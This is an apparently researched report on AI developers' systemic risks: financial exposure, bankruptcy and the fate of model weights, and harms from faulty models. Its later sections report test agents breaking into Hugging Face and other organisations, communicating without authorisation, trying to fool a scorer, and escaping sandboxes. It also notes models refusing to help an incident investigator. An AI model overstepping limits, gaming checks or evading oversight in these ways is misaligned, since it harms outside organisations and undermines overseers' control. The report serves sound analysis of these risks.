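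OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to WorldCom than to Lehman when measured by assets relative to American GDP. WorldCom's assets were worth about 1% of GDP in 2002, and Lehman's about 4% in 2008. OpenAI's balance sheet is about 0.4% of GDP today, and Anthropic's cash and investments are about 0.7%. Both developers' commitments are much larger, but those are promises to buy services in later years.

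The links are more worrying, particularly where a supplier has guaranteed a developer's obligations. UA.News describes a $63 billion deal in which several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't pay, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of what the new company is still owed. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion.

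Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees can make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. AIG did the same thing on a larger scale. But AIG had to hand over cash before most of the debts went bad, whereas Broadcom, according to UA.News, pays only if Anthropic doesn't.

Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post hostile to OpenAI, describes a Wall Street Journal chart that offers evidence of how easily customers switch between developers. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, which lets customers use many developers' models. Its customers can switch much more easily than most businesses, so the chart exaggerates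 how replaceable the models are.

The table applies the five Basel categories loosely, to the economy as a whole instead of to banking.

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Low: more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, though about $750 billion of commitments | Low: about $237 billion of cash and investments, though about $901 billion of commitments |
| Interconnectedness | High for a few companies: about 45% of Oracle's order backlog. No public figure for total bank lending that depends on OpenAI | High for a few companies: Broadcom's guarantees, and stakes worth over $100 billion each at Amazon and Google. No public figure for total bank lending that depends on Anthropic |
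| Substitutability | Easy to replace for most chatbot users, harder for businesses. No evidence of what happens if everyone switches at once | Harder to replace where customers use its coding agents. No evidence of what happens if everyone switches at once |
| Complexity | Uncertain: it is private, and most figures come from leaks | Moderate to high: it publishes accounts, but its obligations run through many other companies |
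| Cross-border activity | Wide: users in most countries, and a Japanese company owns about 13%. No public figure for its debts abroad | Wide: foreign customers, and chips that depend on factories in Taiwan. No public figure for its debts abroad |

Interconnectedness is the only test that strongly supports calling either company too big to fail, but the known exposure is concentrated in a small group of suppliers, most of which can survive the loss.

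The two companies differ most in complexity. Anthropic's prospectus gives far more detail than OpenAI has published, but gaps remain. Anthropic expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed price, and Augment notes that the company left these out of its total. Cape Fear Advisors had to use the filings of four other firms to work out the debts of a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. It found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of those debts.

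Outsiders can be badly wrong even about OpenAI's sales. In late September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, a figure of $70 billion a year was circulating, but the true figure was about $50 billion. OpenAI said the gap came from counting its partners' gross revenue.

### What the bank formula leaves out

A bank normally pays its running costs out of what it earns, so the formula has no category for dependence on new investment. OpenAI relies on investors for about $45 billion of its spending in 2026. If they stopped investing, it could avoid bankruptcy by cutting its annual spending by that amount, but its suppliers would still lose those sales. Much of the economic damage could therefore happen without OpenAI failing. Anthropic currently depends less on investors. Its operations brought in about $2.6 billion more cash than they used in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, although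 it has made future commitments on the assumption that it will keep growing.

The formula also counts contracts but not investors' shared beliefs. Two companies with no dealings with each other can still fall together if investors own both for the same reason. Eisman calls OpenAI systemically important partly on these grounds, saying "It's all one trade" in Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*.

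Most people with a pension or an index fund now have some of their savings in that trade. Khomyn calculates in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that without six technology companies, America's S&P 500 index would have risen about 4% since April instead of 10%. Freedom Bunker reports that technology shares fell in October on news of OpenAI's lower sales and rebounded when the company promised a better end to the year. Investors have since treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently, but they might distinguish between them less carefully in a panic.

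Governments may also want to save a company for military or diplomatic reasons. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI's ambitions with the British East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s partly because the empire relied on it for trade and administration. Leicht warns that AI developers could damage support for AI policy in general if they exaggerate how indispensable they are.

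The American government's actions so far are mixed evidence on this question. The government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable models, which suggests that it considers them strategically valuable, but it also ordered its own agencies to stop using the company's technology. A government with several capable developers can manage without one of them. If only one American company could match the best Chinese models, the government would view that company's failure very differently, whatever its Basel score.

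### WorldCom or Lehman?

The case for comparing AI developers to WorldCom rests partly on how the developers have raised their money. OpenAI, for example, had no debt at the end of March 2026. Its rivals already sell similar services, and other companies could use the data centres built for it, just as the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid before their slump eventually carried other companies' internet traffic.

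Chips become outdated faster than cable, so they are a poorer asset to be left with. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to rent out than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

The WorldCom comparison has a more serious problem. WorldCom could save money by no longer paying interest on its old debts, but OpenAI pays little or no interest. OpenAI would still have to pay for the computers that answer users' questions, so its service would continue only if customers paid enough to cover that cost, or if a buyer expected them to.

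An ending like WorldCom's could also leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Google or Microsoft could afford to buy a failed developer's assets when nobody else could.

The Lehman comparison is right about the hidden links between companies and the number of investors betting on the same outcome. If a developer failed suddenly, lenders might not know which data-centre owners or chip-leasing companies were in trouble, and might stop lending to all of them. But AI developers don't have to borrow huge sums again every day, which is what made Lehman so dangerous. If a run started, it would probably be at a fund or finance company that had borrowed short-term money to invest in AI. Jay Cooke's bank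 was in that position, and OpenAI is more like the railway it financed.

To choose between the two comparisons, regulators would need to know who holds the debt connected to each developer and how quickly those lenders could lose their own funding. If most of the holders are pension funds and life insurers investing long-term money, they can take losses slowly. Losses would be much more dangerous if the holders had funded the debt with 30-day bank loans. Regulators would also need to know whether any of the guarantees require a supplier to hand over cash when a credit rating or a chip price falls, under terms similar to those in AIG's contracts.

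The developers' accounts could also show whether revenue from existing customers would cover the cost of serving them once training stops. An outcome like WorldCom's also requires healthy competitors who want the customers and the buildings, and in early December 2026 OpenAI has at least one such competitor, Anthropic. On that evidence, OpenAI looks more like WorldCom. The comparison is less certain for Anthropic, because its failure would more likely come during a slump that had also weakened its rivals, and because Broadcom's guarantees would come due when used chips were hardest to sell.

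## What happens to the models and the safety work when a developer runs out of money?

A company that bought OpenAI out of bankruptcy would get models that can do harm if nobody looks after them, unlike the telephone network that WorldCom's buyer got. A developer's financial failure could lead to such harm if the weights went to a careless owner, if the people who watch for misuse left while the models were still running, or if the developer had already cut its safety work to save money.

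No frontier developer has gone bankrupt yet. The most prominent recent bankruptcy of an AI company, Builder.ai's parent in June 2025, mostly concerned allegations of fraud, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. It therefore did little to settle how courts will treat model weights, although bankruptcy procedure itself is well established.

### From the filing to the sale

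OpenAI would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep running while it tries to reorganise or find a buyer. Its managers would stay in charge, whereas under Chapter 7 a trustee takes over and sells everything.

A bankruptcy filing immediately triggers an "automatic stay", which requires creditors to stop suing, collecting debts and seizing collateral. A cloud company can't cancel a contract merely because its customer has gone bankrupt, provided the customer pays its new bills. The stay doesn't stop governments from enforcing public-safety laws, so a regulator with the legal power to order a dangerous model offline could still use it.

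Within days of filing for bankruptcy, the company asks the judge for permission to pay wages and take out a new loan. The new lenders usually get repaid before the old ones, and they insist on a budget. Research into the risks of future models would be hard to justify in that budget. Monitoring for misuse is more likely to keep its funding, because a scandal would drive away the customers whose payments the lenders are counting on.

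The company then either sells the business or agrees on a plan with its creditors, who often accept shares in place of what they are owed. A plan can take a year or more, while a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code may take two or three months. One bidder sets a minimum price, others can try to beat it, and the judge approves the winner, who takes the assets free of most old debts. Antitrust agencies initially get 15 days to review such a sale instead of the usual 30, although they can ask for more time.

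### Who could buy the weights?

The obvious buyers are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, which have the computing power to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft may not need to bid, because an agreement announced in October 2025 lets it use the models until 2032. A licensee can usually keep using a bankrupt company's trade secret as long as it keeps paying, and the law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret model weights would probably qualify. Other bidders would presumably pay less for weights that Microsoft could also use.

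Weights count as a trade secret only if their owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that has cut its security staff may struggle to show this, so its creditors have a financial reason to want the weights well guarded. But the law firm Baker Donelson suggests that customers ask for a copy of the weights to be held in escrow by a third party, which would release it if the developer became insolvent. This would help a bank keep its software running, but it would also create another copy that could be stolen.

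A foreign buyer would face fewer written restrictions than before. In January 2025 the American government introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It intended to refuse most applications except those for a list of friendly countries (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*). The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it stayed on the books (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Commerce Department removed the control on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

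The department can still restrict individual models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the department acted after Amazon found what it considered a way around Fable's guardrails. The department could presumably use a similar order to stop a bankrupt developer from sending its weights abroad.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can also review foreign takeovers of American businesses, including bankrupt ones, and the president can block them. After the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the committee let the Chinese company Wanxiang buy most of it, but A123's government business went to an American firm. The committee's authority is less clear if a foreign buyer acquires only a copy of the weights, because a file without staff or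 customers may not count as a business.

### Which promises survive a sale?

A developer's published safety policy is not a contract with the public, and bankruptcy law does not require a company that buys the model weights in a section 363 sale to follow it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a buyer could write its own.

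Some likely buyers have made similar promises. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among the companies that promised the White House to keep their weights in a secure environment and limit access to staff who needed it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises, and the average score for securing weights was 17%. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so their actual practice may be better. An investment fund that bought the weights to resell them would have made no such promise.

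Many of Anthropic's safeguards are built into the company, not its models. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Neither safeguard would apply to a company that bought only Claude's weights. If creditors took over Anthropic itself, they might keep both, but they would have little reason to unless doing so helped the business.

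Bankruptcy law gives privacy promises more protection. A company may not sell personal information in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed for bankruptcy, unless the court appoints an independent ombudsman to examine the sale and finds that the sale breaks no law.

The DNA-testing company 23andMe tested this rule when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million customers. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court appointed an ombudsman. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy. The judge approved the sale that June. By then nearly two million customers had asked the company to delete their data.

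Baker Donelson draws two lessons from the ruling. State privacy laws continue to apply in bankruptcy, and the company is held to its formal privacy policy on the day of filing, not to everything it once wrote on its website. The second lesson could disappoint ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's privacy policy has for years reserved the right to pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, so selling their conversations along with the business would probably not breach it. Californian or European privacy law could still restrict a buyer that wanted to train a new model on those conversations.

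### Chips

OpenAI has few chips to sell because it rents nearly all its computing power. If Anthropic failed, the lenders who financed its leased chips would want to sell or re-lease them, probably in the United States or allied countries.

The developer's chips would be difficult to sell to Chinese companies or to data centres that serve them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. These limits keep computing power from some buyers, but they also reduce what creditors can recover.

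### Staff, and OpenAI's five days in November 2023

A bankruptcy court can't sell a developer's employees, who can resign at any time. Their shares would probably be worthless, so they would have little reason to stay. Events at OpenAI have already shown how quickly a developer's staff might move.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president that evening. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes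 before the public did.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took charge over the weekend while investors and employees pressed for Altman's return. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

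On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. The board had reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, and Anthropic declined. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

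Within one working day, almost all of OpenAI's staff had a new employer ready to take them, and Microsoft already had the rights to the company's technology and the servers to run it. The model weights would have been worth much less to anyone else without people who understood them.

However, OpenAI was solvent, and nobody had to carry out the threat. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and they risked losing that sale if OpenAI collapsed. In a bankruptcy, they would have no share sale to protect and might have no leader to follow as a group. Rivals would more likely hire them a few at a time, starting with those whose skills were most in demand. If the engineers who monitor the models for misuse left in the first month and the bankruptcy sale took three months, the models would run for two months with little supervision.

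The crisis also tested a safeguard, the non-profit board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive it distrusted. The board could not use that power once the staff and the main supplier sided with him. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or money. Anthropic's trust could face a similar problem because, as Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

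### Does a shortage of money make a company less safe?

A company close to bankruptcy has less to lose from an accident. Suppose a developer has $5 billion, its model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would remove the risk. Society should want the safeguard, because it would prevent $200 million of expected damage. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and the safeguard would cost it more than it saves.

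*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI start-ups and argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most of them and leave victims only partly compensated. Its figures are already out of date, since it values Anthropic at about $60 billion, less than half the cash the company now has. OpenAI and Anthropic could both pay $20 billion today, so they would face this problem only as their money ran out.

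The classic evidence comes from airlines. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose published a study of 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) with its accident record the following year, allowing for how much it flew. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. Using the previous year's profits helps rule out the reverse explanation, that accidents drove passengers away and caused the losses. But bad management could still have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

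Later studies of other industries had similar results. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found that workers at American companies suffered more injuries when the companies took on more debt or lost cash, and fewer when extra cash came in. In a 2013 study of airlines, Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios measured late flights and lost luggage. Service got worse as airlines approached bankruptcy but was better during bankruptcy than in the period of distress before it. If AI developers behave similarly, the most dangerous period in an OpenAI bankruptcy might be the year before the company filed, when it would not yet be under court supervision.

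The effect could be stronger at AI developers than at airlines, because inspectors check whether an airline has maintained its planes, while outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has tested a model properly. It could also be weaker, because safety work is too small a part of a developer's costs for cutting it to save the company. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for its AI research went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

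A developer short of money is probably more tempted to rush testing than to dismiss its testers. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a month, skipping a month of testing would get the developer $2 billion sooner, which is far more than it could save by cutting those jobs.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The policy, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Employees reportedly told one critic that it bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he sailed past the sirens.

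Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The company now promises to delay development only if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it committed to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single developer could achieve the strictest safeguards by itself.

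Critics, including Tech Trenches in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, suspect that money was the real reason. Twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic had announced that it had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. It was not short of cash, but investors who pay such a price expect fast growth, and a promise to stop training threatens that growth.

If developers loosened their safety rules because they were short of money, they would do so when cash ran low and tighten the rules again after raising more. If competition were the cause, even rich developers would loosen their rules soon after a rival caught up, and they would make any remaining promises depend on what rivals do. If a developer had honestly changed its mind, its staff would probably have made the new arguments before the old rule became burdensome, and the developer would accept new burdens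 in its place.

Competition is the explanation that fits Anthropic best. The new promise explicitly depends on its lead, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, even with its present wealth. But there is also some evidence that the company changed its view. It had already dropped another 2023 promise, to define its next level of safeguards in detail before it needed them. Asked about this in May 2025 for Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company replied that it had revised the system in October 2024. Competition is also hard to separate completely from money, because a developer that falls behind loses customers and then investors.

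Developers have also accepted delays for the sake of safety. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights better, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter when it paused.

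Having money doesn't guarantee safety work either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get computing power. No frontier developer has yet come close enough to insolvency to show how it would behave.

### When running out of money might make things safer

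Training the next model is one of the largest costs a struggling developer can cut, so insolvency may stop a risky project. But the overall danger doesn't fall if a rival carries on similar work, perhaps with the same staff and data centres. A general loss of confidence in AI would slow development more than OpenAI's failure alone, because rivals would also have less to spend.

A stronger owner might also guard the weights better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uneven security among developers and warns that a thief could run stolen models without the original safeguards. It found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Google or Microsoft could afford far more protection than a bankrupt start-up, though hackers have broken into Microsoft's own email systems. The weights would be most exposed before a sale closed, while employees who expected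 to lose their jobs still had access.

If nobody bought the weights, a Chapter 7 trustee could normally abandon them as worthless. But in a 1986 case about a site contaminated with toxic oil, the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from a known danger. No court has decided whether that reasoning covers a dangerous AI model, and it would prevent abandonment only if a law required someone to secure or destroy the weights. Deleting them would cost almost nothing, but a trustee who has to raise money for creditors might hesitate to destroy something that could still sell.

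## How could one developer's faulty system harm people who never used it?

A developer's models can do harm even when its finances are sound. A faulty model can hurt people who have never used a chatbot, because their bank relies on it or because an agent breaks into a company that holds their data. Criminals can misuse a model that works perfectly, and thieves could copy its weights. Models also help to build their successors, which could inherit their faults. The evidence is best for agents, because several broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

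### One flaw shared by many users

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, which hurt many people who had never heard of CrowdStrike. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail at once because they rely on the same faulty component.

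A widely used AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. If every firm uses a different system and the failures are independent, about ten firms have a failure in an average year, and together they lose $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.15 firms, which equals about $31 million in losses. The yearly loss would exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years.

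If all thousand firms instead use one model, with a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it makes them all fail, the expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the firms lose nothing in most years and $10 billion in, on average, one year out of 100. An insurer with $200 million in reserve could cover the independent failures in almost any year, but it would need fifty times as much to cover the shared flaw.

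Even $10 billion may be too low for the bad year, because firms that fail together can't help one another. A hospital whose software breaks can normally send patients to another hospital, but not if that hospital has the same problem.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three developers' models. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and the economy slowed. As a precedent, they cite the attacks of September 2001, after which the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Their scenario is a worst case, not a forecast, and most of the loss comes from how insurers and businesses react. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so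 he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Using several models reduces the damage from any one flaw. If the thousand firms split evenly among four models, each with an independent 1% risk per year, a flaw in one model costs $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion. However, a flaw turns up in about four years out of 100, so the expected loss doesn't change. Models from different developers are also less independent than this assumes, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Researchers have found that a prompt written to get around one model's safeguards sometimes works on other developers' models.

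A developer can also release an update in stages. If it gives a new version to 5% of its customers and the flaw shows up before the rest receive it, 50 firms lose $500 million in total. CrowdStrike sent its update to everyone at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later, after the damage was done. Staged release works badly for flaws that take a long time to appear. A model that misjudges mortgage applications only when house prices are falling could pass every early check in a rising market.

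Backups limit what each firm loses. If the firms could return to older software quickly enough to cut their losses from $10 million to $100,000 each, the bad year would cost $100 million. Backups help less with silent degradation, because firms don't know they need to switch.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and when it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

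The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through one of the company's internal services. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

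According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

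Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets, and said that the software it distributes was clean. For outsiders, this was the most important finding, because developers around the world download files from Hugging Face. A harmful change to a popular file could have spread to companies that had no dealings with OpenAI.

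OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a test of hacking skills turned into a real attack because agents cheated, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation, and adopted one another's goals. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during it. METR explains that some tasks really were impossible, because the flaw that an agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited.

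The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, whereas METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

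METR found that some agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating, but that is hard to maintain for at least these agents. If the agents had simply misunderstood the limits of the test, clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent the attack.

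OpenAI did not stop the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, the day agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company began stopping the test runs that day and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

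A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents running ExploitGym, but the team on duty advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

The damage figures depend on what the two companies reported. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR investigation, notes that it did not cover the extent of the break-in. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Both companies have reasons to play down the harm, but Hugging Face has less reason to protect OpenAI, and the two companies' accounts of what the agents reached broadly agree.

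### Other agent incidents in 2026

Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had been running with faulty settings since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

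*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases, across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which AI agents reached outside organisations' systems in July and August. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

In the case involving Google's technology, an outside company called Trajectory Labs told agents in October to obtain answers to mathematical problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research group that owns the real problems. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that they sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a test page that Epoch had set up to study them. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch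 could not confirm this independently.

In both this experiment and the July intrusion, agents faced an impossible task, kept trying and had a way to reach the internet. Developers can reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, stop it after a fixed time and cut off its internet access. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. That would make the same attack less likely from a customer's agent, but the safeguards didn't protect Hugging Face, because the harm happened during testing.

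The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something problematic. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a developer that ran the test 200,000 times would record about 3,000 attempts, even if every one failed.

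A few of the other episodes did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website and posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users. Sam Altman has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident OpenAI has seen.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The complaint also alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. If this is true, the company was noticing problems much faster than in July but still had no reliable way to stop them automatically.

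### Misuse for cyberattacks

A model can be misused even if nothing is wrong with its aims. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, useful help from the model, and safeguards that fail.

OpenAI's 2025 framework ranks models by how dangerous their abilities could be. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. The company says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The Critical rating describes what Astra could do without those limits, not damage anyone has done with it.

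Hackers already use less capable models. Google's security researchers reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out which flaws software updates fixed, then attacking organisations that had not installed the updates. According to Enikos' *Google* (2026), Google said that this happened without human involvement, but its description of the threat level still includes at least one human operator. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that the attackers were exploiting unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, not using new methods.

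The same models also help defenders. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But the first commercial models it tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Stricter safeguards would have made this problem worse, so a developer can't reduce the risk from misuse simply by refusing more requests.

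### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The lower one covers known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card (a technical report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

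Both statements can be true, because a model could save an expert team a lot of time without enabling the team to make a new kind of weapon. But both are the developer's own judgements, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests behind them.

The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

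About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either.

The result counts against the claim that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a capable virologist, but the percentages represent only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial could therefore have missed a fairly large benefit. It also used models from mid-2025 and did not study the experts Anthropic worries about.

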